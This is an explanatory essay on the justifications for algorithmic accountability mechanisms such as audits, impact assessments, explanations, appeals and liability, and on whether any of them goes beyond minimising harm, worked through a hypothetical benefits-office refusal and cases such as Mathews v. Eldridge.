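# Justifications for algorithmic accountability, and whether any of them goes beyond minimising harm

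## Accountability mechanisms and what it means to justify one

Algorithmic accountability is the practice of making people and organisations answer for the automated systems they build or use. Such systems score loan applicants, sift job candidates and help officials decide who receives public money. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several accountability mechanisms, including audits, impact assessments, explanations, appeals and legal liability. The usual justification for them is that automated decisions can hurt people and somebody has to catch the mistakes. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists have considered in different ways whether there is any other justification, and they often mean different things by "accountability".

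### An actor and a forum

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to provide a count of what they owned. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens notes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the relationship has since completely reversed, and rulers now account to their subjects. The word's meaning has also become less precise. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it.

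Bovens's remedy was a narrow definition of accountability, which much of the writing on algorithms has borrowed. An *actor* has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All these parts must be present, so an office that publishes its data for no particular audience is transparent but has not accounted to anyone until some forum examines the data. Bovens also separates accountability from participation, such as consulting residents before acting, because accountability in his sense concerns past conduct.

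Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind, since many of them cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people. Consequences can also include a ruined reputation or a reward. For Bovens, answering to a forum differs from merely volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if none follow.

### A refusal at the benefits office

Suppose a woman applies to a benefits office for income support. An automated system that the office bought from a software company compares her application with payroll records, estimates her income over the past three months and classifies it as above the limit. The office refuses her claim. She cannot learn from the refusal alone whether the estimate was right, or whether an official did anything more than sign the decision.

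The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a system with some of these features. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the model picks out benefit claims for review, and the department says that staff will make all the decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that, since February 2026, people in the UK who face a significant decision based on personal data and on automated processing alone have had the right to obtain information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not cover a decision in which a human had a meaningful part, even if the machine's output influenced it. Whether a claimant has these rights would therefore depend on what the official did before signing.

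Before switching the system on, the office may have to write an impact assessment, a forecast of whom the system could hurt and what the office will do about it. Those at risk might include people with irregular wages, whose payroll records can cause it to make errors. The assessment has a forum if a regulator can question the office about its choices and hold up the launch, but not if the office just posts the document on its website and nobody can query it. With such a regulator, the assessment resembles a practice that Bovens does discuss, in which a parliamentary committee makes ministers defend their position before they leave for Brussels and change it if the defence fails. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on this kind of documentation, adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, and examines the barriers people meet when they demand changes to a harmful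 system. The claimant belongs to that public, and although the assessment concerns people like her, the office does not answer to her for it.

An audit takes place once the system is running. The auditor might draw two thousand refusals, recalculate each income by hand and compare the error rates for salaried and casual workers. The forum is the auditor together with whoever receives the report, because many audit bodies can only expose a failing and recommend a fix. In Bovens's account, parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. Because this sort of audit looks for errors across a population, it could find that one refusal in a hundred is wrong and lead the office to repair the fault without anyone opening a wrongly refused claimant's file.

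The office sends her a letter explaining that her income was above the limit. Here she is the forum herself, though a weak one. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes explanation as a one-way flow in which the organisation selects the content and succeeds if the recipient understands it. She may understand the letter perfectly and still have no way to check the income figure. By Bovens's definition, an explanation alone supplies the account but leaves out the questioning, the judgement and the consequences. Explanation is probably better seen as a component that other mechanisms need.

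Unlike the letter, an appeal takes the case to a tribunal, which can question the office, decide whether the refusal was right and replace it. Stewart sets out five ways in which a challenge can fail, and each could happen here. The office might give no reason, or give one without letting the claimant see the payroll data. Even if she has the data, there may be no tribunal that will hear her, or the tribunal may have no settled test for a bad estimate. Finally, she may win and the office may leave her record as it was. Stewart also surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had reached a result, people who obtained at least some of the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. He warns that the gap almost certainly reflects selection, and eleven cases are very few. The figures show where challenges fail, but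 they can't be used to estimate how much access to evidence would have helped the people who lost.

Liability is decided in court. Suppose the claimant fell behind on her rent and sues for damages. The court has to decide who the actor is, since an official signed the refusal, a manager bought the system and an engineer at the software company wrote the matching rule. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that courts often avoid it by holding the organisation itself to account. Liability also offers a different remedy from an appeal. Cranefield and Oren report four remedies that writers on public services distinguish: redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. A successful appeal provides redress. Damages provide compensation, and may be large enough to act as a sanction. An audit is more likely than either to provide the guarantee against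 recurrence.

### What people mean by an accountable office

All of these are mechanisms, or parts of them. People also use "accountable" as a compliment, and Bovens later separated the two uses in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010). As a virtue, accountability means that an official is open, fair and willing to answer for their conduct. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement under which a forum can hold an actor to account, however the actor behaves. A benefits office could have either without the other. A manager might phone claimants to explain their refusals although nobody can make her do it. Another might stonewall every enquiry even though claimants can take the office to a tribunal and regularly win.

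Bovens finds accountability much harder to define as a virtue than as a mechanism, because the standards for the virtue vary with role, period and political outlook. The term also lends itself to rhetoric. He cites a survey of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 that found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 proposed bills in every two-year term, though most of those bills hardly used the word again.

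The ambiguity can make a mechanism look easier to justify than it is. "The tribunal makes the office accountable" is true by definition if it means only that the office must now answer to a forum, but it is a claim about effects, and needs evidence, if it means that officials become more open and fair. Bovens has effects in mind when he calls mechanisms "instrumental in achieving accountable governance", and he reports doubts about them in the same article. Some scholars describe a trap in which administrators under constant scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without serving the public any better.

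Accountability mechanisms differ in whom the account is for. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) sorts them using two terms from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Accountability* (2014). Forensic accountability is a person's liability to have a tribunal assess his actions against an established norm. Agent accountability is the duty of someone who acts on another's behalf to report his actions to that person, the principal. Waldron's example is an estate agent, whose client may ask for a full account, judge it by whatever measure she chooses and dismiss him. A defendant in court, by contrast, faces a standard that existed beforehand, and in Waldron's view he answers to the law more than to any person.

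The benefits office is accountable in both ways. It faces forensic accountability at the tribunal and in court, and it owes agent accountability to the ministry whose money it spends, as the software company does to the office. An institution can do well at one and badly at the other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which two political scientists found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics could both be right, but they talked past each other because neither side said which sense of accountability it meant. A benefits office that reported immaculately to its ministry but had no working appeal would be open to the same dispute.

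Waldron also argues that an agent owes his principal an account simply because he is handling her business, even when his conduct has been impeccable and she has no thought of dismissing him. He later uses this point in an argument about democracy. Bovens makes possible consequences part of the definition of accountability, but the two views conflict less than they seem to, because Waldron's principal keeps the power to sanction or replace her agent. Waldron denies that the duty to report arises only when she is thinking of using that power.

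### What a justification has to do

A complete description of an accountability mechanism doesn't settle whether to have it. In *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw (2005) holds that every accountability regime answers six questions: who accounts, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard and with what effects. Why anyone should set up the regime is a seventh question, which is easily confused with the questions of which standard to use and who may demand the account.

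The standard a forum applies can differ from the reason for creating the forum. A minister might create the appeal tribunal purely to spare people wrongful hardship, but the tribunal need not ask how much the claimant suffered. It will ask whether the office applied the income rules correctly, and the minister may well believe that this kind of tribunal prevents the most hardship. Conversely, an auditor could measure only the hardship that wrongful refusals cause, even though parliament ordered the audit to keep control of an agency that spends public money. Showing that a forum judges by harm therefore does not show that reducing harm is the reason for having it. If Lechterman is right that accountability can check compliance with standards but cannot supply them, the standard has to come from somewhere else in any case.

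Who may demand an account is also a separate question. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, treats being harmed through blameworthy action as almost always enough to place someone in the forum, the group entitled to demand an account. This leaves open whether harm is necessary. Someone whose claim was correctly refused might want a hearing, as might a taxpayer or a charity that advises claimants. A person who cares only about preventing harm could admit all of them, reasoning that more complainants will find more errors.

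An instrumental justification for having an accountability mechanism appeals to its effects. According to Bovens's 2010 article, mechanisms can give voters control over government, deter corruption, help agencies learn, and bring some closure after a disaster. Cranefield and Oren's survey of the literature adds trust to these benefits. Only some of them are reductions in harm, so a person can deny that accountability is only for reducing harm and still justify it entirely by its results.

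A non-instrumental justification defends a mechanism by what it is or expresses, regardless of its effects. Stewart gives one when he argues for access to evidence on the grounds of procedural fairness, the idea that people affected by a decision deserve a chance to present evidence. He also gives an instrumental justification, arguing that outside challenges uncover defects that organisations would otherwise miss. The two are compatible as long as the tribunal corrects mistakes.

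To distinguish instrumental from non-instrumental justifications, suppose that the office is always right. The tribunal has full power to overturn refusals and hears every appeal with care, but it never finds an error, and nobody learns anything or feels any better for the hearing. There is then no instrumental reason to keep the tribunal, since it costs money without improving any outcome. There may still be a non-instrumental reason, because turning the claimant away unheard might wrong her by denying her something she is due, even if it left her no worse off. Such a reason need not be decisive, and how much spending it could justify is a separate question.

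The claim that accountability is about minimising harm can accordingly mean any of three things:

- Harm reduction is *enough*. If a mechanism lowers expected harm by enough to be worth its cost, its defenders need show nothing more.
- Harm reduction is *necessary*. A mechanism that does not lower expected harm by that much lacks an adequate justification, whatever else speaks for it.
- Harm reduction is the *only ground*. Nothing else counts in favour of a mechanism at all.

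Harm minimisation, as a doctrine about which mechanisms are justified, holds that reducing harm is both necessary and sufficient. The doctrine could be right about which mechanisms are justified without fully explaining why. Suppose every tribunal that gives claimants a fair hearing also happens to prevent enough harm to outweigh its burdens. Harm reduction would then correctly identify the justified tribunals, but the fairness of the hearing might still be part of what justifies them. Conversely, someone could think harm reduction is the only ground for a mechanism and still reject the doctrine. She must think it necessary, since a mechanism that didn't reduce harm would have nothing in its favour, but she need not think it sufficient. For example, an audit that reduced wrongful refusals by searching claimants' private messages might reduce harm on balance and still be impermissible.

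No single counterexample therefore refutes all three readings. If the audit of private messages is unacceptable, reducing harm is not enough to justify a mechanism. If the tribunal that never finds an error is worth keeping, reducing harm is not necessary either, and it cannot be the only ground. A less extreme case is enough to refute the only-ground reading. If two tribunals prevent the same harm at the same cost, but one hears the claimant and the other decides on the papers, anyone who prefers the hearing for a reason other than harm accepts a second ground.

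## The justifications found in scholarship and policy

If two tribunals prevent the same harm, anyone who prefers the one that hears the claimant needs to give a reason other than preventing harm. Scholars have classified the possible justifications in several ways, and governments have written their own into laws and consultations. These lists are hard to compare because they were made for different purposes. Some collect the reasons other people give, while others are meant as tests for judging existing arrangements.

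### Five logics in research on algorithms

Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, complained that writers present accountability as a good thing without saying clearly what they expect it to achieve. He found five "normative logics" in the academic literature: verification, representation, social licence, fiduciary duty and legal compliance. In their ordinary senses, these terms suggest quite different things to want from the benefits office.

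- *Verification* means checking that a system performs as its makers say. If the software company advertises that its income estimates are right 99 times in 100, an auditor can recalculate a sample and find out.
- *Representation* means that somebody speaks for people who could not each question the office themselves. An elected committee or a claimants' council might do this.
- *Social licence* is the public acceptance an organisation needs in order to keep operating, on top of any legal permission. In *Algorithmic accountability* (2018), Hetan Shah argues along these lines that algorithms need a "licence to operate" from the public, based on trustworthiness.
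- *Fiduciary duty* binds someone who looks after another person's affairs, such as a trustee, to put that person's interests first. It is close to Waldron's agent accountability, with a demand for loyalty added to the duty to report.
- *Legal compliance* means following the rules that apply. A regulator might ask whether the office had the authority to use payroll records at all.

Donia looks closely at how much power to act each logic presumes people have. This matters to the claimant because she cannot audit the software, and she can hardly withdraw a social licence from the only office that pays income support.

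A person could support any of the five because it reduces harm, even though none is named after harm. For example, someone might want income estimates verified to prevent wrongful refusals. Like most of the other lists, this one doesn't include reasons for wanting what it describes.

### Three tests for public bodies

In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) asked why public accountability matters. They found three recurring answers in scholarship and policy documents, usually unstated, and turned each into a test.

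The *democratic* answer is that accountability lets voters control government. Citizens delegate power to representatives, who delegate the drafting and enforcement of laws to ministers, who delegate the work to ministries and agencies. Each party in the chain holds the next to account, and voters judge the result in elections. An arrangement passes the test if elected bodies can find out what officials did and make them change it to suit those bodies' preferences. Parliament would need to be able to discover that the benefits office misjudges casual workers' incomes and to stop it. The arrangement would still pass if parliament knew about the errors and was content with them.

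The *constitutional* answer comes from Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, who feared that concentrated power would be abused and wanted other institutions to check it. Courts and audit offices need the power to investigate officials and to impose penalties that deter abuse. They judge whether conduct was lawful, whatever the majority prefers.

The *learning* answer is that accountability makes government more effective. Officials who expect questions look for better ways of working, and other agencies learn from the published reviews. The forum has to be strong enough for officials to take it seriously but safe enough for them to admit mistakes. Bovens and colleagues describe the aim as keeping officials "smart and sharp", whereas the constitutional aim is to keep them honest.

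They applied the tests to the boards that oversee Dutch government agencies, using a field study of eight boards and interviews with around 40 people. The boards met about every two months and did well on the learning test because they were good at asking awkward questions about future plans. They did badly on the constitutional test because they could demand access to an agency's buildings and records but hardly ever used the power. In 2004 the social security agency UWV caused a scandal by overspending on its new head office. Its board had approved general guidelines for the move but had not monitored how managers followed them. The boards also failed the democratic test. One member said, "I'm not here to help the minister," and the boards tended to side with the agency whenever it clashed with the minister.

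The favourable result on learning is the least secure because it relies on what board members, agency staff and ministry officials said about how useful the boards were. Still, the study shows that the answers are distinct, since a single arrangement can serve one and neglect the other two.

Bovens and colleagues add two functions that their tests leave out. Accountability can support the legitimacy of the political system, and after a disaster it can provide catharsis, because a public inquiry lets victims voice their grievances and lets those blamed explain themselves. In the three main perspectives, the refused claimant appears almost only as a voter or as a client whose feedback might improve the service. People with a grievance of their own appear mainly under catharsis, which the article calls a secondary effect.

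### Goals within a mechanism and missions behind it

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, build on Bovens's definition, adding that the actor and the forum must recognise each other's authority and that the arrangement must limit the actor's power. They then list four goals:

- *Compliance* binds the actor to ethical, legal or technical standards. The benefits office might have to show before launch that its software meets an accuracy threshold.
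- *Report* means recording conduct so that the actor can explain it and the forum can challenge it.
- *Oversight* means gathering evidence and evaluating what the actor did or plans to do.
- *Enforcement* attaches consequences, such as fines, prohibitions or compensation.

Lawmakers can stress some of these over others. Novelli and colleagues call accountability proactive when it tries to prevent bad outcomes, mainly through compliance and early oversight. They call it reactive when it responds to an event, mainly through reporting and enforcement. An impact assessment is proactive in this sense, and an appeal is reactive.

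The four goals largely restate Bovens's definition, so calling enforcement a goal does little to explain why the office should face it. Novelli and colleagues come closer to explaining this with what they call the missions of AI governance. The mission of value harmonisation, which means getting the people who build and use AI to converge on values such as fairness, favours compliance. The mission of trust favours oversight and report, and the mission of distributing the costs and risks of AI favours enforcement.

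Harm first comes up in this last mission, which aims for a distribution that encourages innovation, prevents or minimises damage and secures redress for victims. The mission therefore concerns who bears a loss as well as how large it is. A liability rule that moved the cost of wrongful refusals from claimants to the software company could serve it even if the total loss stayed the same.

### Four goods, and a doubt about all of them

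Dawson and Maricut-Akbik (2020), in *Procedural vs substantive accountability in EMU governance*, wrote about the EU's Economic and Monetary Union, the arrangements for running the euro and coordinating economic policy. They proposed four goods that accountability should deliver. *Openness* makes conduct visible to outsiders, *non-arbitrariness* limits officials' discretion, *effectiveness* concerns measured performance, and *publicness* requires officials to act in the public interest. Dawson later applied the same four goods to private actors in *The accountability of non-governmental actors in the digital sphere* (2023).

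A forum can pursue each good in two ways. *Procedural vs substantive accountability in EMU governance* distinguishes between holding actors to account for the quality of their decision-making process and for the merit of the decision itself. If the good is effectiveness, a procedural forum would ask whether managers at the benefits office measured the software's error rate before they switched it on, while a substantive forum would ask whether the rate was low enough to justify using it. An office that measured the rate carefully could satisfy the procedural forum even if the rate was very high.

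The political theorist Roy Heidelberg doubts that accountability is a good to be improved. In *Reconsidering the Good of Improving Accountability* (2023), he argues that modern accountability is valuable only as a tool for reaching someone's goal, and that it strengthens bureaucracy and experts at the public's expense. A principal who wants perfect accountability writes rules for every situation, until the agent has nothing left to decide. An official at the benefits office who followed a script for every case would be perfectly accountable and exercise no judgement. Heidelberg contrasts accountability with responsibility, which calls for judgement when no rule applies. He points out that a parent can say "raising my children is my responsibility" but cannot sensibly call it "my accountability".

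The point about grammar is weak evidence about institutions. A tribunal can ask an official why she used her discretion as she did, and she can answer only if she had some. Heidelberg's objection is stronger against checklists and performance targets, which can lead to the trap Bovens mentions, where officials get better only at satisfying their forums.

### What governments say accountability is for

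In April 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, began a request for public comment (Federal Register, 2023) by asking what accountability mechanisms such as certifications, audits and assessments are for. It also asked whether their value lies mostly in promoting trust among outsiders or in changing an organisation's internal processes, and how the answer might affect policy. A benefits office seeking public trust would want to publish its audit, but it might get franker findings from a confidential audit if it mainly wanted to improve.

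The agency partly answered its own question in the introduction, where it wrote that accountability mechanisms can build trust by helping to hold organisations to account for improving their AI products, which realises the benefits of AI and reduces harms. On this account, trust comes from real improvement. The agency also recognised that too narrow an audit can create a "false sense" of assurance, so outsiders might trust a system more even though nobody had improved it.

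The request then listed eight goals that people had proposed for accountability measures, and asked how far they trade off and whether a single team or instrument could pursue them all. Four mainly concern harm:

- The system does not contribute substantially to harmful discrimination.
- It does not contribute substantially to harmful misinformation and other distortion.
- It protects privacy.
- It is legal, safe and effective.

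The fit is loose, because a system can break the law without hurting anyone, and effectiveness is more a benefit than the absence of a harm. The remaining four are about how an organisation treats people and runs itself:

- *Explanation:* affected people have received adequate information about the system's uses, capabilities and limits.
- *Contestation:* there has been adequate consultation with affected people, who can challenge outputs and obtain redress.
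- *Contestation, in part:* adequate human alternatives, consideration and fallbacks exist. A fallback also prevents harm when the software breaks down.
- *Clear responsibility:* the organisation using the system has clear lines of responsibility and the right skills.

The agency's wording follows the same division. The first four goals each have "the AI system" as their subject, while the others each state that there is, or has been, adequate explanation, consultation or management. An auditor could begin to assess the harm goals by testing the software, but would have to examine the organisation to assess the rest.

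As with Donia's logics, a person could still value the last four goals for the harm they prevent. The agency used "harm" broadly. In its next question, it counted human autonomy and the democratic process among the things exposed to systemic or collective risks of harm. If harm covers that much, a claimant who cannot challenge a decision might already be harmed. The agency published its conclusions in a 2024 report.

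EU legislators give their reasons for the AI Act, adopted in 2024, in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start. The first recital lists several purposes, including a better-functioning single market, wider use of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI. A later recital supports a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk decisions, so that they can exercise their other rights. The explanation is owed to the person as an individual, but only if she believes the decision adversely affected her health, safety or fundamental rights.

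Earlier EU texts use accountability more as a way to ensure that other principles are followed. Novelli and colleagues report that the General Data Protection Regulation makes whoever controls personal data responsible for following its principles and requires them to be able to demonstrate that they have done so. They found a similar use in reports by the EU's expert group on AI, where accountability ensures compliance with the other requirements for trustworthy AI.

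Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers the federal government's own systems. Its stated objective is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society while making decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. It also states that decisions should be procedurally fair. Like the EU recitals, the directive emphasises risk reduction, but it differs in including risks to the institution and the aim of making decisions interpretable.

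The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. By 2023, 46 countries had adopted them, according to the Federal Register. Under the accountability principle, those who develop and operate AI must answer for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, according to their role. A 2024 revision gave more prominence to risk management and to traceable records that let people analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The accountability principle mostly sets out who must answer, and the reasons for holding them accountable come largely from the other principles, which include human rights, transparency and safety.

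### Six families

The reasons in these lists fall into six families. *Harm* justifications aim to prevent or reduce setbacks to people's interests. *Assurance* justifications aim to give outsiders evidence that a system meets stated claims or standards, and *trust* justifications aim to secure the confidence or acceptance that such evidence might support. *Governance* justifications aim to control and direct those who hold power. *Reasons-owed* justifications rest on the idea that people subject to a decision are due an explanation and a chance to respond. *Responsibility* justifications aim to settle who must answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) appeals to responsibility when it argues that decisions need not be fully automated to raise questions of accountability, because some human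 agent always controls the automation and is responsible for it.

Some placements in the table are debatable. Learning could go under harm, but Bovens and colleagues describe its aim as effective government, which includes benefits too. Fiduciary duty would belong with reasons owed if the person whose affairs the actor manages is also the person the decision is about, as a doctor's patient often is. An empty cell means that no item on the list fits best in that family, though the list's authors may still accept the reason.

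Few of the entries on harm come from the scholarly lists, and many come from governments. The entries on the duty to give people reasons follow much the same pattern, perhaps because most of the scholars asked how to control institutions, while the officials also had to say what a person affected by a decision could expect.

| Family | Donia | Bovens and colleagues | Novelli and colleagues | Dawson and Maricut-Akbik | US request in the Federal Register | EU AI Act, Canada, OECD |
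|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | | | Distributing costs and risks | | Preventing discrimination and distortion; privacy; legality, safety and effectiveness | Protection from harmful effects (EU); lower risks (Canada); risk management (OECD) |
| Assurance | Verification | | Oversight | Openness | Evidence for outsiders | Traceable records (OECD) |
| Trust | Social licence | Legitimacy | Trust | | Outsiders' confidence | Use of trustworthy AI (EU) |
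| Governance | Representation; legal compliance | Democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives | Compliance; value harmonisation | Non-arbitrariness; effectiveness; publicness | Changes to internal processes | Single market (EU); accurate and consistent decisions (Canada) |
| Reasons owed | | | Report | | Explanation; human alternatives; consultation, contestation and redress | Right to an explanation (EU); procedural fairness (Canada) |
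| Responsibility | Fiduciary duty | Catharsis | Enforcement | | Clear lines of responsibility | Duties according to role (OECD) |

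## Harm minimisation

Governments usually list reducing harm among their reasons for accountability. Under harm minimisation, reducing harm is the test of whether any mechanism justifies its burdens.

The argument starts from the burdens that accountability imposes. An audit takes up staff time that the benefits office could spend on claims, an appeal delays the final decision, and liability may lead the software company to raise its prices. Anyone who wants to impose these burdens has to say what somebody gains from them, and the obvious answer is that fewer people lose money, health or opportunities through bad decisions. Defenders of the view can recast most other reasons for accountability as ways to prevent harm, so they can hold that the harm a mechanism prevents is the only thing in its favour.

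Critics mainly dispute that last step. But unlike vaguer appeals to openness or fairness, the view gives a practical way to decide how much accountability to require. Hardly anyone wants a tribunal for dull song recommendations, while many people want one for refused benefits, and the difference in what people stand to lose explains this well. The view also makes the dispute partly empirical. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024) observes that recent scholarship has tied concerns about AI's effects on society to the concept of harm, but whether that concept can cover every complaint is disputed. To compare harm with cost, a defender of the view needs fairly definite harms, such as lost income or worse health.

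### Four routes to less harm

A mechanism can lower harm by deterrence, detection, correction or compensation.

Deterrence works before anyone makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful refusal costs a claimant £1,500, that a court makes the office pay the whole loss, and that one wronged claimant in ten sues. Each error then costs the office £150 on average. A manager who looks only at her budget will spend up to £150 to prevent an error, so she will reject a check that costs £400 per error prevented, even though each error costs a claimant £1,500. Raising the penalty or making it easier to sue would change her mind.

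Detecting a fault allows the office to repair it. This is especially useful with software, because a bad matching rule repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas officials tend to make different mistakes. A single repair can protect every later claimant, including people who would never have complained.

Correction replaces the wrong decision. A successful appeal restarts the claimant's payments and stops her loss from growing, but if it takes a year she may already have lost her home.

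Whether compensation reduces harm is less obvious, because moving £1,500 from the office to the claimant doesn't change the total loss. It does reduce harm if she would suffer more from the loss than the office would, which is very likely if she is behind on her rent. It also supports deterrence by making the office pay for its errors.

The routes to reducing harm can interfere with one another. Staff who expect punishment for every recorded error have a reason to stop recording errors, so a harsher penalty might prevent some mistakes while hiding others. A harm minimiser would judge the penalty by its combined effect.

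### Harm compared with what?

Working out a mechanism's effect means comparing what happens under it with what would have happened without it. In *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018) apply this kind of comparison to algorithms. They argue that any evaluation of an algorithm's fairness must consider the foreseeable effects of its design, implementation and use on individuals' well-being. They define and estimate those effects using counterfactual methods from statistics and computer science.

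Let W(d) be the claimant's well-being if the office takes decision d, and W(a) her well-being under some alternative a. The effect of the decision is W(d) − W(a), and the decision harms her if this is negative. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person, because the office either refuses her or pays her. Researchers can instead estimate an average difference, for example by following applicants with incomes just above and just below the limit and comparing the two groups.

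Wood and Altman also presented this research in a talk on accountability. Joho the Blog's *A Harm-reduction framework for algorithmic accountability* is a set of live notes on the talk, and the blogger warns readers to expect mistakes. According to the notes, the speakers counted wealth, health, life satisfaction and the meaningful choices open to a person as the main dimensions of well-being. They discussed COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges would still have their own biases without the scores, so the harm the tool does depends on how they would have decided without it. The speakers also argued that equal error rates can impose unequal burdens. A wrongful jail sentence affects more of a juvenile's remaining life than an adult's, so a tool that erred equally often with both would hurt juveniles more.

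The framework goes beyond minimising total harm because it also covers who bears the harm. Altman and colleagues call a decision unfair if it predictably harms some people in a way that is unconscionably disproportionate to the benefits it produces elsewhere, or if disadvantaged groups suffer more harm for those benefits. A welfare system could lower total harm and still be unfair in either way. Someone who wants a single total could give extra weight to losses suffered by people who are already badly off, but would then need to justify the weights.

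The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen tries to explain more of what looks like unfairness as harm. *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* considers systems that put a minority at a disadvantage without ever using group membership as an input. Many computer scientists would test such a system for equal error rates between groups, or for some other kind of parity. Thomsen raises the levelling-down objection that equality can be achieved by making the better-off group worse off. If the benefits office wrongly refused 4% of casual workers and 1% of salaried workers, it could equalise the rates by making more mistakes about salaried workers, and nobody would gain. He concludes that this kind of discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm, and that differences in vulnerability affect how much harm a decision causes. He allows that it may also be bad for other reasons, so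 his argument supports harm as a ground without showing that it is the only one.

### The weighing in court

American constitutional law has a test that resembles the harm minimiser's. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a disabled worker whose benefits the government stopped in 1972, relying on medical reports and his written answers. Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before the payments stopped.

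The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk of wrongly depriving someone of that interest under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguards would take.

One can turn these factors into an inequality, although the Court did not. Let Δp be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of an error, L the loss an error causes, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth having if Δp × L is greater than C.

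On the first factor, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Eldridge would receive back payments if he won, so his only interest was in uninterrupted income while he waited. The wait for a hearing and decision was more than a year, and the Court accepted that the hardship might be significant. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and other public assistance might be available. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

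On the second factor, the two sides disputed the error rate, offering figures from 3.3% to 58.6%. The higher figure was the reversal rate among reconsidered decisions that people appealed further. Across all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2%. About three quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was two months, and leaving them out produced the 3.3% figure. Anyone who estimates the value of appeals faces the same choice of denominator, and people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone refused. The Court added that written medical reports suited this kind of decision, so an oral hearing would probably correct fewer errors than in a welfare case.

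When the US Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge in Mathews v. Eldridge, it expected that most recipients would demand a hearing if their payments continued until the hearing took place. It said the expense might eventually "come out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited.

Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture was repossessed, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back payments cannot fully undo such losses. This part of his dissent is compatible with weighing harm against cost, because he was arguing that the majority underestimated the harm. Other critics object that the weighing neglects the claimant's dignity. The majority itself held that financial cost alone could not settle the question, and it included among a safeguard's benefits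 society's greater assurance that the action is just, so it did not treat the matter purely as accounting.

### When accurate systems make appeals fail

An example with invented figures shows what the inequality implies for appeals. A benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each wrong decision costs the person concerned £1,500. Appeals cost £2 million a year to run and undo half of the total loss. The table compares an office that gets 4% of its decisions wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong.

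| | 4% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions | 4,000 | 500 |
| Loss before appeals | £6,000,000 | £750,000 |
| Loss undone by appeals | £3,000,000 | £375,000 |
| Cost of appeals | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Net benefit of appeals | £1,000,000 | −£1,625,000 |

Appeals prevent enough harm to justify their cost at the careless office, but not at the accurate one. They break even when about 2.7% of decisions are wrong. Below that rate, a harm minimiser should close the tribunal unless it reduces harm in some other way. On this view, the case for appeals weakens as automated systems improve. A committed defender of harm minimisation would accept this and spend the £2 million on something that prevents more harm. But a person wrongly refused by the accurate office loses the same £1,500 as one wrongly refused by the careless office, and she is denied an appeal because her office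 makes few mistakes in other people's cases.

The result depends on three assumptions, and a defender of appeals can question each of them without rejecting the harm view. One is that the cost of appeals stays fixed. If it fell in proportion to the number of errors, the accurate office would pay £250,000 for its appeals and they would pass. The cost probably would not fall that far, because people whom the office correctly refused can appeal too, and a tribunal needs staff and premises however few errors there are.

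Another assumption is that every error causes the same loss. Better software might remove the easy mistakes and leave the most damaging ones, such as refusals of people with complicated lives and no savings. With 500 errors a year, appeals would break even if the average loss per error were £8,000.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. The office may be accurate partly because its staff know that claimants can appeal. With appeals, the accurate office's claimants lose £375,000 and the tribunal costs £2 million, a total of £2.375 million. If closing the tribunal let the error rate rise to 2%, claimants would lose £3 million, and keeping it would have been cheaper. The tribunal would be justified if the error rate without it rose above about 1.6%. The likelihood of that depends on how much people change their conduct when they know they must answer for it.

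### Does being held to account change conduct?

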